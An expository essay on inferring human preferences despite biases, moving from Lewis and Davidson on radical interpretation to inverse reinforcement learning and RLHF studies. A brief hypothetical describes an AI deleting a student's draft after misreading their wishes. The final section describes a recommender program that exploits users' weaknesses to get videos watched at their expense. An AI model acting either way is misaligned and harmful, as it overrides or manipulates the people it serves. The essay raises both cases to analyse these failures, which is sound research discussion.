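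This isn't a reason to ignore testimony. Armstrong thought a program trained on a great many statements, and on statements about those statements, would give a definition of human values that was "not completely useless" but probably had hideous failures in unusual cases. He preferred to have programmers first choose the main emotions and the main stories people tell about themselves, then train the program to recognise these before it interpreted people's answers. He admitted that this also consists of humans answering questions, but claimed that some questions make a better starting point than others. That is plausible, but he offered no test of it.

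### Three versions of anchoring

The follow-up also returns to anchoring, with three versions of the experiment. The first is the usual one with an irrelevant number, in a quiet classroom. In the second, the seller either insults or compliments the participants, and Armstrong would bet that they offer more after a compliment. In the third, the seller does the same, but the participants know that the whole exchange, including their decisions, will be broadcast to the world.

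Suppose that each version raises the average offer for a keyboard from $25 to $35. Armstrong would call the shift a bias when a random number causes it, perfectly rational when a public insult does, and somewhere in between when an insult does. Behaviour shifts by the same amount each time, so the difference in verdict has to come from the person judging it. People regard a random number as irrelevant to what anyone values, an insult as relevant, and a public insult as very relevant.

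Armstrong concluded that rationality is largely a theory about what doesn't matter. It also includes logic, since anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. But nobody calls a man inconsistent for choosing cereal over curry at breakfast and curry over cereal at lunch. To call him inconsistent, we would have to judge that the difference between breakfast and lunch doesn't matter, and that judgement doesn't come from logic.

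Armstrong thought the line between real preferences and quirks comes from the stories people tell about themselves, in which they have a few rich emotions, such as shame and joy, rather than thousands of small, unconnected tastes. A liking for prices close to the last number heard doesn't fit such a story, so people dismiss it as a quirk. He admitted that this was vague, and that other people and cultures would draw the line elsewhere.

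One reader of the post applied the same thought to money pumps, cycles of trades that leave a person poorer each time round. A person who enjoyed being anchored might gladly pay for it, as other people pay for the cinema, and so might not be irrational, although economists and philosophers often treat money pumps as proof of irrationality. Someone who didn't know that people enjoy films might think cinemas were pumping them for money. An observer needs some account of what people care about before calling the anchored shopper biased, and behaviour alone doesn't provide one.

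A friend deciding whether to buy the keyboard for $30 would need such an account. If the extra $10 is a bias, the keyboard is worth $25 to the shopper, and buying it loses $5. If it reflects a real taste, the keyboard is worth $35, and not buying it misses a $5 gain. Knowing that the shopper isn't anti-rational doesn't help the friend decide, because the shopper wants the keyboard in both cases.

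### A man who shouts when he sees a lion

Philosophers of language faced a similar problem decades earlier. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* begins with W. V. Quine, who argued that there is no single correct way to translate what another person says.

Donald Davidson studied radical interpretation, which means working out what someone's sentences mean from evidence available to a person who doesn't know the language. According to *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), this evidence can't include detailed knowledge of the speaker's beliefs, so the interpreter has to work out meanings and beliefs together. An example adapted from David Lewis shows why that is hard. Karl shouts "Ionlay!" whenever a lion appears. The word may mean that a lion is here, and Karl may believe that one is. Or it may mean that no lion is here,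 and Karl may always believe, wrongly, that he is safe. The second account reverses both the meaning and the belief, and the two reversals cancel, as in a mirror pair.

Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should prefer the first account. The interpreter looks for a theory on which the speaker is "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by the interpreter's own standards. Davidson later admitted that "charity" was a misnomer.

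The principle also counts against the full mirror of the tea drinker, who wants to be cold, poor and unhappy but achieves none of these. It is much less help in deciding whether the person wants tea or coffee, since neither is a strange thing to want.

### Lewis's six principles

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis starts from every physical fact about Karl, including what he would do in other circumstances, and asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis lists six principles that a correct interpretation should more or less satisfy. The last column shows how each principle affects the hypothesis that Karl wants the opposite of what he says and chooses.

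| Principle | What the interpreter should find | Effect on the reversed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, given the life he has had | Excludes wanting poverty and pain, but not wanting coffee |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | Excludes wanting coffee and always taking tea |
| Truthfulness | He wants to say things only when they are true, and expects the same of others | Excludes wanting to speak falsely and failing |
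| Manifestation | He normally believes what he could be got to say | Excludes hidden beliefs unless he has a reason for secrecy |
| Generativity | His language follows finite and preferably simple rules | None |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same in his language as in ours | None by itself |

Lewis's Manifestation principle covers beliefs. He thought there should be a companion principle for desires but didn't see quite how to state it. Such a principle would include the assumption that stated regret is accurate, and the exceptions Armstrong ran into suggest why the principle is hard to state.

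Rationalization does the most to exclude the anti-rational planner, but it isn't enough alone. The man on the sofa satisfies it if he wants to do exactly what he does, including complaining about it. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott, 2023) explains how Lewis later dealt with this. Principles that connect desires to behaviour allow many interpretations, so Lewis added "principles of humanity", which limit what a person can intelligibly want. A basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. So would a basic desire to live a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. A reward function that lists every situation and gives 1 to whatever the man does in it is surely less intelligible than either.

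If Rationalization is taken strictly, the man's remark is also false, because watching television must have been the best option by his own wishes. Elliott argues that many critics have read Lewis too strictly. Lewis thought that, as a matter of common sense, we credit people with only "a modicum of rationality", which allows for wasted evenings but not for a whole life of choosing the worst option. An interpreter still can't tell from this looser principle which evenings the man wasted.

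### Objections to charity

Lewis himself criticized the crude form of charity, in which the interpreter assigns Karl as many of the interpreter's own beliefs and desires as possible. Karl may never have had reason to share them, and an interpreter should even assign him the mistakes we would have made with his evidence. Lewis's improved version requires only that the same way of reasoning and the same basic values could lead to both our attitudes and Karl's, given our different lives. Even this holds only approximately, because Karl's upbringing may have taught him to like raw eel.

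Lewis also doubted Davidson's procedure because it relies so heavily on speech. He was inclined to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from everything Karl does, without giving his speech special attention, and then to work out what his words mean. On this approach, the interpreter at first treats the remark about exercise as a noise the man makes on the sofa, much as in Armstrong's reply. The interpreter decides what the man wants before learning what the remark means, so the remark can't serve as an independent check on that decision.

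Interpreters must also decide whose standards to use. Lewis imagined someone objecting that what Karl ought to want is only our opinion, and asked in return whether it would be better to go by an opinion we don't hold. That is a good answer for one interpreter, but less good for two who disagree, like the Americans and Indians in Miller's study, who explained the same behaviour in different ways. Both groups would assume that Karl wants to eat and to avoid pain, so their disagreement hardly affects whether he wants the opposite of what he says and chooses, but they might well disagree about which of his habits are mistakes.

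### Evidence, convention or meaning

Lewis divides the common-sense theory of persons into a definition and an empirical claim. Under the definition, something counts as a person's system of beliefs and desires only if it more or less satisfies the theory's principles. The empirical claim is that almost every human being has such a system.

Repeated trials are evidence for the empirical claim because they can rule out that the person is choosing at random, which would give an interpreter no reason to think they wanted either drink. On this view, the principle that people mostly act on their wants is part of the definition of "want", so watching Karl choose provides no evidence for it.

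Armstrong similarly made normative assumptions part of the definition of a person's reward function. But Lewis thought everyone who uses the word "want" already shares the definition, whereas Armstrong was thinking of machines that have to be given a definition and might be given the wrong one.

The link between wanting and choosing isn't an arbitrary convention like driving on the left. If we agreed to say that people "want" whatever they reliably avoid, anyone who cared about them would bring them the things they "wanted" least. This seems a good answer to the case of the relabelled drinker, who differs from an ordinary tea drinker only in how we describe them. The miserable drinker is a harder case, because each cup makes them unhappy, and defining "want" so that they want tea doesn't show that anyone should give it to them.

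A definition of this kind also allows exceptions. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis says he had stated the problem too individualistically. He describes a model of pocket calculator in which a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. In one defective calculator, the same state has different effects. Lewis would still say the number is in the register, because that is what the state means in calculators of this model generally.

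A tea drinker could be defective in the same way. If their brain is in the state that is a desire for coffee in other people, then on Lewis's view they want coffee, even if they take tea every time. Such cases have to be exceptional, so the definition rules out everyone wanting the opposite of what they choose, but it allows that this person does. To find out, an experimenter would have to compare the person's brain with other people's. Lewis added that human brains might turn out to differ so much that the comparison is of little use, and an interpreter would then have only the facts about the one person being interpreted.

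Lewis ended the original paper with a "credo". If anyone proved that all the known constraints allowed two perfect but different interpretations of a person, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. With behaviour and simplicity as the only constraints, the mirror pair comes very close to such a proof, and Rationalization looks very much like the missing constraint. Lewis offered no argument that a missing constraint will always turn up. He also set aside cases where no interpretation fits perfectly and several compromises fit about equally well, such as the confused desires of a compulsive thief. A man who says he should be exercising but keeps watching television may be another such case.

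### How much each assumption settles

An interpreter can settle whether a person wants something or its opposite with one short assumption, such as "people usually get more of what they want than of what they don't". The assumption has to cover every area of life, or the person's wishes could still be read as reversed in the areas it leaves out. It can be very rough, because someone who acts on their wants only 60% of the time still satisfies it.

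Telling biases from tastes takes many more assumptions. Suppose a shopper has thirty habits like paying more after a compliment, and each is either a bias or a taste. Even if we assume the shopper doesn't want the opposite of what they say and choose, there are 2³⁰ ways to sort the habits, or more than a billion. A rule such as "random numbers don't matter" may sort several habits at once. But Armstrong couldn't firmly classify even the effect of the private compliment as a bias or a taste.

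Mistakes about single habits usually cost less than mistakes about direction. A friend who misjudges the extra $10 loses $5 on a $30 keyboard, while one who thinks the shopper hates keyboards would turn down a free one and lose at least $25. But five of the smaller mistakes also cost $25, and the assumption about direction prevents none of them. The friend of the man on the sofa can't use that assumption to decide whether to switch off the television either. The man often exercises and often watches television, so he presumably wants both. To judge whether he wants to watch television this evening, the friend has to decide how far to trust what he says about it.

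## Programs that learn preferences and biases together

A programmer who wants a computer to help the man on the sofa has to decide in advance how far it should trust what he says, while a friend can decide this from one evening to the next. In inverse reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies a planner and a record of what someone did, and the program searches for the reward function that would make this planner produce the record. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn and to obtain reward functions for training artificial agents.

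For the second purpose, a false account of the person may be good enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a program must get someone's intentions right if it is meant to find out what they want, but not if it is only meant to imitate them. They describe the three planners that most researchers use. In the first, the person always takes the best action. The second is the noisy-choice rule, where the value of an action now includes everything it leads to later. In the third, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for varying their actions, which roughly models someone who avoids plans that a single slip would ruin. Each planner fixes the sign before the program is given any data, because the first and third assume the person maximises and the second requires a positive β.

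### Alice and the donut shop

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) wrote planners with two human failings, false beliefs and temptation. They modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = $55 today, so $100 now is better. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today, while $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23. Someone who discounts this way will therefore plan a month ahead to wait for the $110, but take the $100 when day 30 arrives.

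In the researchers' example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and she stops for a donut instead. Suppose the café is worth 10 to her and the donut shop 6 (these figures are invented), and she divides each by one plus the number of steps to get there. When the café is five steps away and the donut shop three, she values them at 10/6 ≈ 1.67 and 6/4 = 1.5, so she heads for the café. Two steps later the values are 10/4 = 2.5 and 6/2 = 3, and she goes in for a donut. Evans and colleagues call Alice "naive" because she doesn't foresee this change. Beth has similar tastes but is "sophisticated", so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An observer who allowed only for random mistakes might conclude that Alice prefers donuts and that Beth enjoys walking.

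The program tries many combinations of tastes, beliefs, noise and susceptibility to temptation, and calculates how probable each makes the observed route. The route often isn't enough to identify a single combination. For example, Beth may have been avoiding the donut shop, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed.

The researchers then compared the program's explanations with people's. In one experiment, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had chosen the café before, and they rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. In another, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations, which mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The program's three most probable kinds of explanation matched theirs. In the last experiment, the walker ate donuts twice and went to the café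 once. The program assigned a 59% probability to the walker preferring the café, and a slim majority of people (54% of 50) agreed. A version of the program without temptation inferred a preference for donuts.

The noise parameter in these planners ranges from zero (random choice) to infinity (perfect maximisation). Allowing negative values would make the mirror pair possible again, even in planners that include discounting and false beliefs. The reversed Alice would set out for the café because it seems the worst option, then stop at the donut shop because it seems even worse up close.

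None of the subjects seems to have suggested this, and the experiments gave them no reason to. The experiments therefore show that the program interprets Alice much as other people do. This is useful, but people could all share a mistaken assumption about her. Evans and colleagues wanted later work to find a better standard than human judgement.

### Learning the planner from data

A programmer who decides in advance which biases people have may choose the wrong ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a program designed to account only for temptation might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. A helpful AI might then delete the draft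 so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner and the reward function together. They simulated people moving through random mazes on a 14 × 14 grid, where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty and any attempted step could slip sideways. There were twelve kinds of simulated people: a perfect planner, a naive planner, a sophisticated planner, one that saw only nearby rewards, two that misjudged the risk of slipping, and a noisy version of each.

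The researchers used a neural network as the planner, with a structure that imitates a standard method of finding the best route. The program adjusted this network and its guesses about the rewards until the predicted moves matched the observed ones. The researchers scored the guesses by finding the best route under the guessed rewards and measuring what percentage of the maximum true reward it collected.

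The researchers first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar mazes. This doesn't exclude the mirror pair, since someone could also minimise reward in every maze. They therefore tried two further assumptions. In one version, the program knew the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. In the other, it knew none, but the researchers first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner. The table also shows a version with neither assumption, and a program that used an exact planner and assumed that people make no mistakes.

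| Simulated person | Some rewards known | Near-optimal start | Neither | Exact planner, no mistakes assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 86.9 | 88.5 | 2.6 | 98.1 |
| Naive about temptation | 91.1 | 87.5 | 2.6 | 96.1 |
| Noisy | 91.4 | 91.3 | 2.6 | 8.7 |
| Noisy and naive | 98.5 | 75.8 | 2.6 | 47.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 89.5 | 86.4 | 2.6 | 71.9 |

The version with neither assumption scored 2.6 for all twelve people, about the same as random rewards would, which suggests that its guesses had little to do with what any of them wanted. The guesses weren't the reverse of the true rewards either, since pursuing reversed rewards would have led to heavy penalties. Yet this version predicted behaviour best, so a programmer who chose between these programs by their predictions would have picked the one with the least accurate guesses about what people wanted. When the researchers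 moved the walls, it predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version with a near-optimal start and 25.7% for the exact planner, which had recovered the rewards almost perfectly. Several moves are often equally good, so even a correct account can predict the wrong one.

The No Free Lunch theorem describes this problem. It applies when any planner is allowed. The two successful versions worked because the researchers had excluded most planners by supplying rewards or a starting point, so these results are not evidence against the theorem.

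The last column shows that a mistake about how people plan can greatly lower the score even with the right sign. The exact planner never treats a person as wanting the opposite of what they pursue, but it assumes that every step is deliberate, so its score falls from 98.1% to 8.7% when the person makes random mistakes.

Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed. Learning the planner worked better than using the same network with a wrong assumption, but they thought the inaccuracy of a neural planner outweighed this benefit. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, programs would need to combine learning with what people already know about human biases. But they compared learning with the exact planner only on the perfect planner's behaviour. Averaged over all twelve simulated people, both learning methods comfortably beat the exact planner, so the case for learning was stronger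 than they suggested, at least for people who make noisy choices. They had not tested either method on real people.

### How each assumption excludes the mirror

If the programmer supplies some of the rewards, the program can exclude the mirror pair directly. For example, if the programmer specifies that the tea drinker wanted tea on Monday, and the tea drinker took tea, the program can rule out the anti-rational planner, which would have taken coffee. It can then use the planner it has learned to infer from Tuesday's choice what the person wanted that day.

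This assumption doesn't require people to be competent. If someone acted against their own wishes, correct reward labels for Monday would show it, and the program could allow for it on Tuesday. But if the programmer reversed Monday's labels, the program would infer that a competent tea drinker is anti-rational and get Tuesday's rewards wrong too.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Shah about the paper for a podcast, suggested paying people in lottery tickets so that experimenters would know the rewards. Two tickets give twice the chance of the prize, so by the usual theory of rational choice they are exactly twice as good as one, whereas $200 may not be twice as good as $100. But two tickets would be exactly twice as bad as one for someone who wanted to avoid the prize, so the method has to assume, as Filan noted, that people would rather have a ticket than nothing.

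The near-optimal start works less directly. The network begins as a perfect planner, and training changes it in small steps that improve its predictions. To reach the mirror pair, it would have to reverse its response to every reward, and its predictions would probably be worse for much of the way. Shah told Filan that he used this method because it was the first he thought of, and agreed that penalising the network for moving away from the perfect planner might be easier to control. With either method, the program would probably misread an anti-rational person, because a perfect planner with reversed rewards would already fit that person's behaviour.

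By the time of the interview, Shah had become more sympathetic to the noisy-choice rule. He thought a model of people mainly needed to give every action a reasonable probability and to make better actions more probable. The second condition excludes the mirror pair. He still expected the rule to go wrong when people make the same mistake every time, because the rule would then imply they wanted the result.

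### What the right sign leaves open

Skalse and Abate prove that if the noisy-choice rule is true and β is positive, a program can determine how good every possible policy is relative to every other, as long as it uses the inferred rewards in the environment where it learned them. It still can't find the exact reward function, because some changes to the rewards don't affect behaviour there.

One such change is potential shaping, which assigns any number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which the person discounts each later step. If γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall, then moving from the hall to the kitchen adds 9 to the reward. Returning to the hall on the next step subtracts 10, or 9 after discounting, so the round trip gains nothing. Staying in the kitchen forever subtracts 1 per step, which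 also totals 9 after discounting. The person therefore has no new reason to enter the kitchen or avoid it.

The program also can't determine how a reward divides between the possible results of an action. Suppose a tea machine works half the time, and the person values pressing the button at 1 whatever happens. They would behave the same way if they valued a working machine at 101 and a broken one at −99, because the average is still 1. If the machine then deteriorates slightly and works 49% of the time, pressing the button is still worth 1 under the first reward function, but under the second it is worth 0.49 × 101 − 0.51 × 99 = −1. A helper that had wrongly inferred the second function would stop pressing the button, even though the planner has the right sign and the inference was perfect for the old machine. A program that favoured smaller numbers would avoid this particular mistake, but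 Skalse and Abate show that no standard method can guarantee that rewards will carry over to an environment that works differently.

Skalse and Abate also ask what happens if the programmer's planner is slightly wrong. In the noisy-choice rule, a wrong value of β does no harm as long as both the assumed and the true values are positive, because it only rescales the rewards. But an error in γ, or in the description of how the environment responds to actions, can be serious however small it is. On a scale where a reward function and its exact reverse are a distance of 1 apart, for any limit below 0.5, some reward function produces a larger error. This is a worst case, and they mention experiments by Chan and colleagues in which better models of human biases reduced the error.

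Another of their results is that two people can have opposite preferences and behave almost identically if neither cares much. Someone with a very slight preference for tea might choose it 50.25% of the time, and someone with an equally slight preference for coffee might choose tea 49.75% of the time. A small error in measuring either person's behaviour could reverse the inferred preference, but a helper who then poured the wrong drink would hardly disappoint them.

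*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) confirms that under the noisy-choice rule no amount of data removes the ambiguity from potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous ranges of states and actions, and adds that behaviour can't reveal the rewards for events that never happen. If nobody ever offers the tea drinker cocoa, for example, their choices can't show how much they like it. More varied environments still help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that environments which respond to actions in sufficiently different ways can guarantee that rewards carry over, even if the program can't fully identify those rewards.

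Other researchers have weakened the assumption of competence without dropping it. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), the programmer sets a limit, ε, on how much each person's behaviour could lose them, and the program keeps every reward function consistent with that limit. In the mirror pair, suppose the best drink is worth 1 and the worst −1. Someone who always takes tea loses nothing if they want tea and 2 per cup if they want coffee. A limit of 0.5 per cup therefore excludes the coffee reading, but a limit of 2 allows it. The programmer has to choose the limit without knowing what the person wants.

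A program can also estimate β and the rewards together. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives a person a separate β for each feature of a task, because people attend to some features more than others. A person showing a robot how to carry a cup might concentrate on keeping it level and forget about the laptop underneath. The robot then asks for a new demonstration with attention to the neglected feature. The researchers set a high β for that feature because the robot asked the person to attend to it, so the robot doesn't have to infer the value from the movements.

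### Teaching people to fit the model

If people don't fit a program's assumptions about them, the programmer can change the assumptions or try to change how people behave. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (revised April 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried changing how people answer. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a program on people's comparisons of pairs of examples.

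The examples here were short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching the destination. Two paths can be compared by the points collected along them, which the paper calls partial return, or by loss, meaning how far each path falls short of the best possible decisions.

Comparing points and comparing losses can give opposite answers. Suppose one path collects two coins in three moves but heads away from the destination, and another goes three moves straight towards it. The first scores −1 and the second −3, so someone who compares points prefers the first with probability 0.881. But the first path also leaves the vehicle six moves further from the destination, so it ends up 4 points worse. Someone who compares losses prefers the second with probability 0.982. If a program learns from that person's answers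 but assumes they compare points, it will estimate that each coin is worth −2 rather than +1. This reverses the person's preference for coins, even though the program correctly assumes that people favour what they think is better.

The researchers taught everyone the scoring rules, then tried several ways to influence how people used them. Groups of about 40 compared paths with or without the relevant totals displayed. In groups of ten, people learned to calculate one of the totals and then each judged 50 pairs of paths. Both methods moved people's answers towards the intended rule, whichever rule it was, and the differences from untrained groups were statistically significant (p < 0.01).

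The training worked less reliably when people had to apply it to a new game. Those who had learned to compare points still did so significantly more than the control group, but those who had learned to compare losses did not. The researchers suspected that calculating losses had tired them. There was also less room for improvement because the control group already fitted the loss rule fairly well.

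The easiest method was to change the question. Each group of nine people saw either "Which path do you prefer?" or a version designed to favour one of the rules. Asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved answers towards comparing points (p < 0.05), but the researchers describe the effect as relatively small. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect on how well the answers fitted the loss rule. In a game with random teleportation, a question meant to encourage a third rule significantly moved people towards the loss rule instead.

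These tests compare individual answers, but 50 answers from one person are weaker evidence than one answer each from 50 people, so the smaller experiments need repeating. Better conformity also didn't always lead to better inferences. People trained to compare points did so, but the program learned worse reward functions from them than from the control group. The researchers attribute this to the ambiguity that remains when a program's only data is which path collected more points.

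The researchers could measure all this because they had told people to aim for points and assumed that people adopted that goal. Shah and colleagues similarly supplied known rewards. Outside the laboratory, a company could train people to answer by a particular rule, but it would still have to assume that they applied the rule to what they wanted rather than to its opposite.

### Learning people's weaknesses

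A program that has learned that Alice gives in to donuts could plan a route to the café that avoids the donut shop. A program run by the shop could use the same information to send her past its window. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue that a program is more dangerous when it has learned people's irrationalities than when it has learned their values. A program that has learned only someone's values has to offer them something worthwhile to influence them, whereas one that has learned only their weaknesses can influence them only by exploiting those weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong would therefore rather have an AI learn values directly than learn biases first and infer values from behaviour.

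They illustrate this with a simulated website that recommends one video a day from 1,000. Each video has five features that match or miss the user's preferences and five that exploit weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The probability that the user watches to the end is

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²),

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. Watching is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to the user, compared with 0 for doing something else.

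Suppose one video has Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.5, and another has Δ_R² = 0.2 and Δ_p² = 0.05. The user would finish the first with probability 0.58 and gain 5 from it. They would finish the second with probability 0.78 and lose 10 from it. A program designed to get its videos watched will recommend the second.

In the simulation, a program that knew everything about its users and tried to get videos watched succeeded about 77% of the time, and its users' average reward was about −2.4. A program that always picked the video the user would most prefer succeeded about 46% of the time, but its users' average reward was about +3. Programs that started with only the preferences or only the weaknesses were equally good at getting videos watched. The one that started with preferences did less harm at first, but as it also learned the weaknesses, its recommendations became worse for the user and closer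 to those of the program that knew everything.

The simulation supports only part of the argument. Gorman and Armstrong built it so that satisfying a preference benefits the user and exploiting a weakness doesn't, so it could hardly have shown that knowing weaknesses was the safer starting point. The difference in starting knowledge disappeared with time, while the difference between the two goals remained. If a program's goal was to sell donuts, hiding Alice's weakness for them would therefore only delay the harm, because the program could learn the weakness by watching her. Hiding it from a program that was trying to help her would prevent that program from choosing the longer route.
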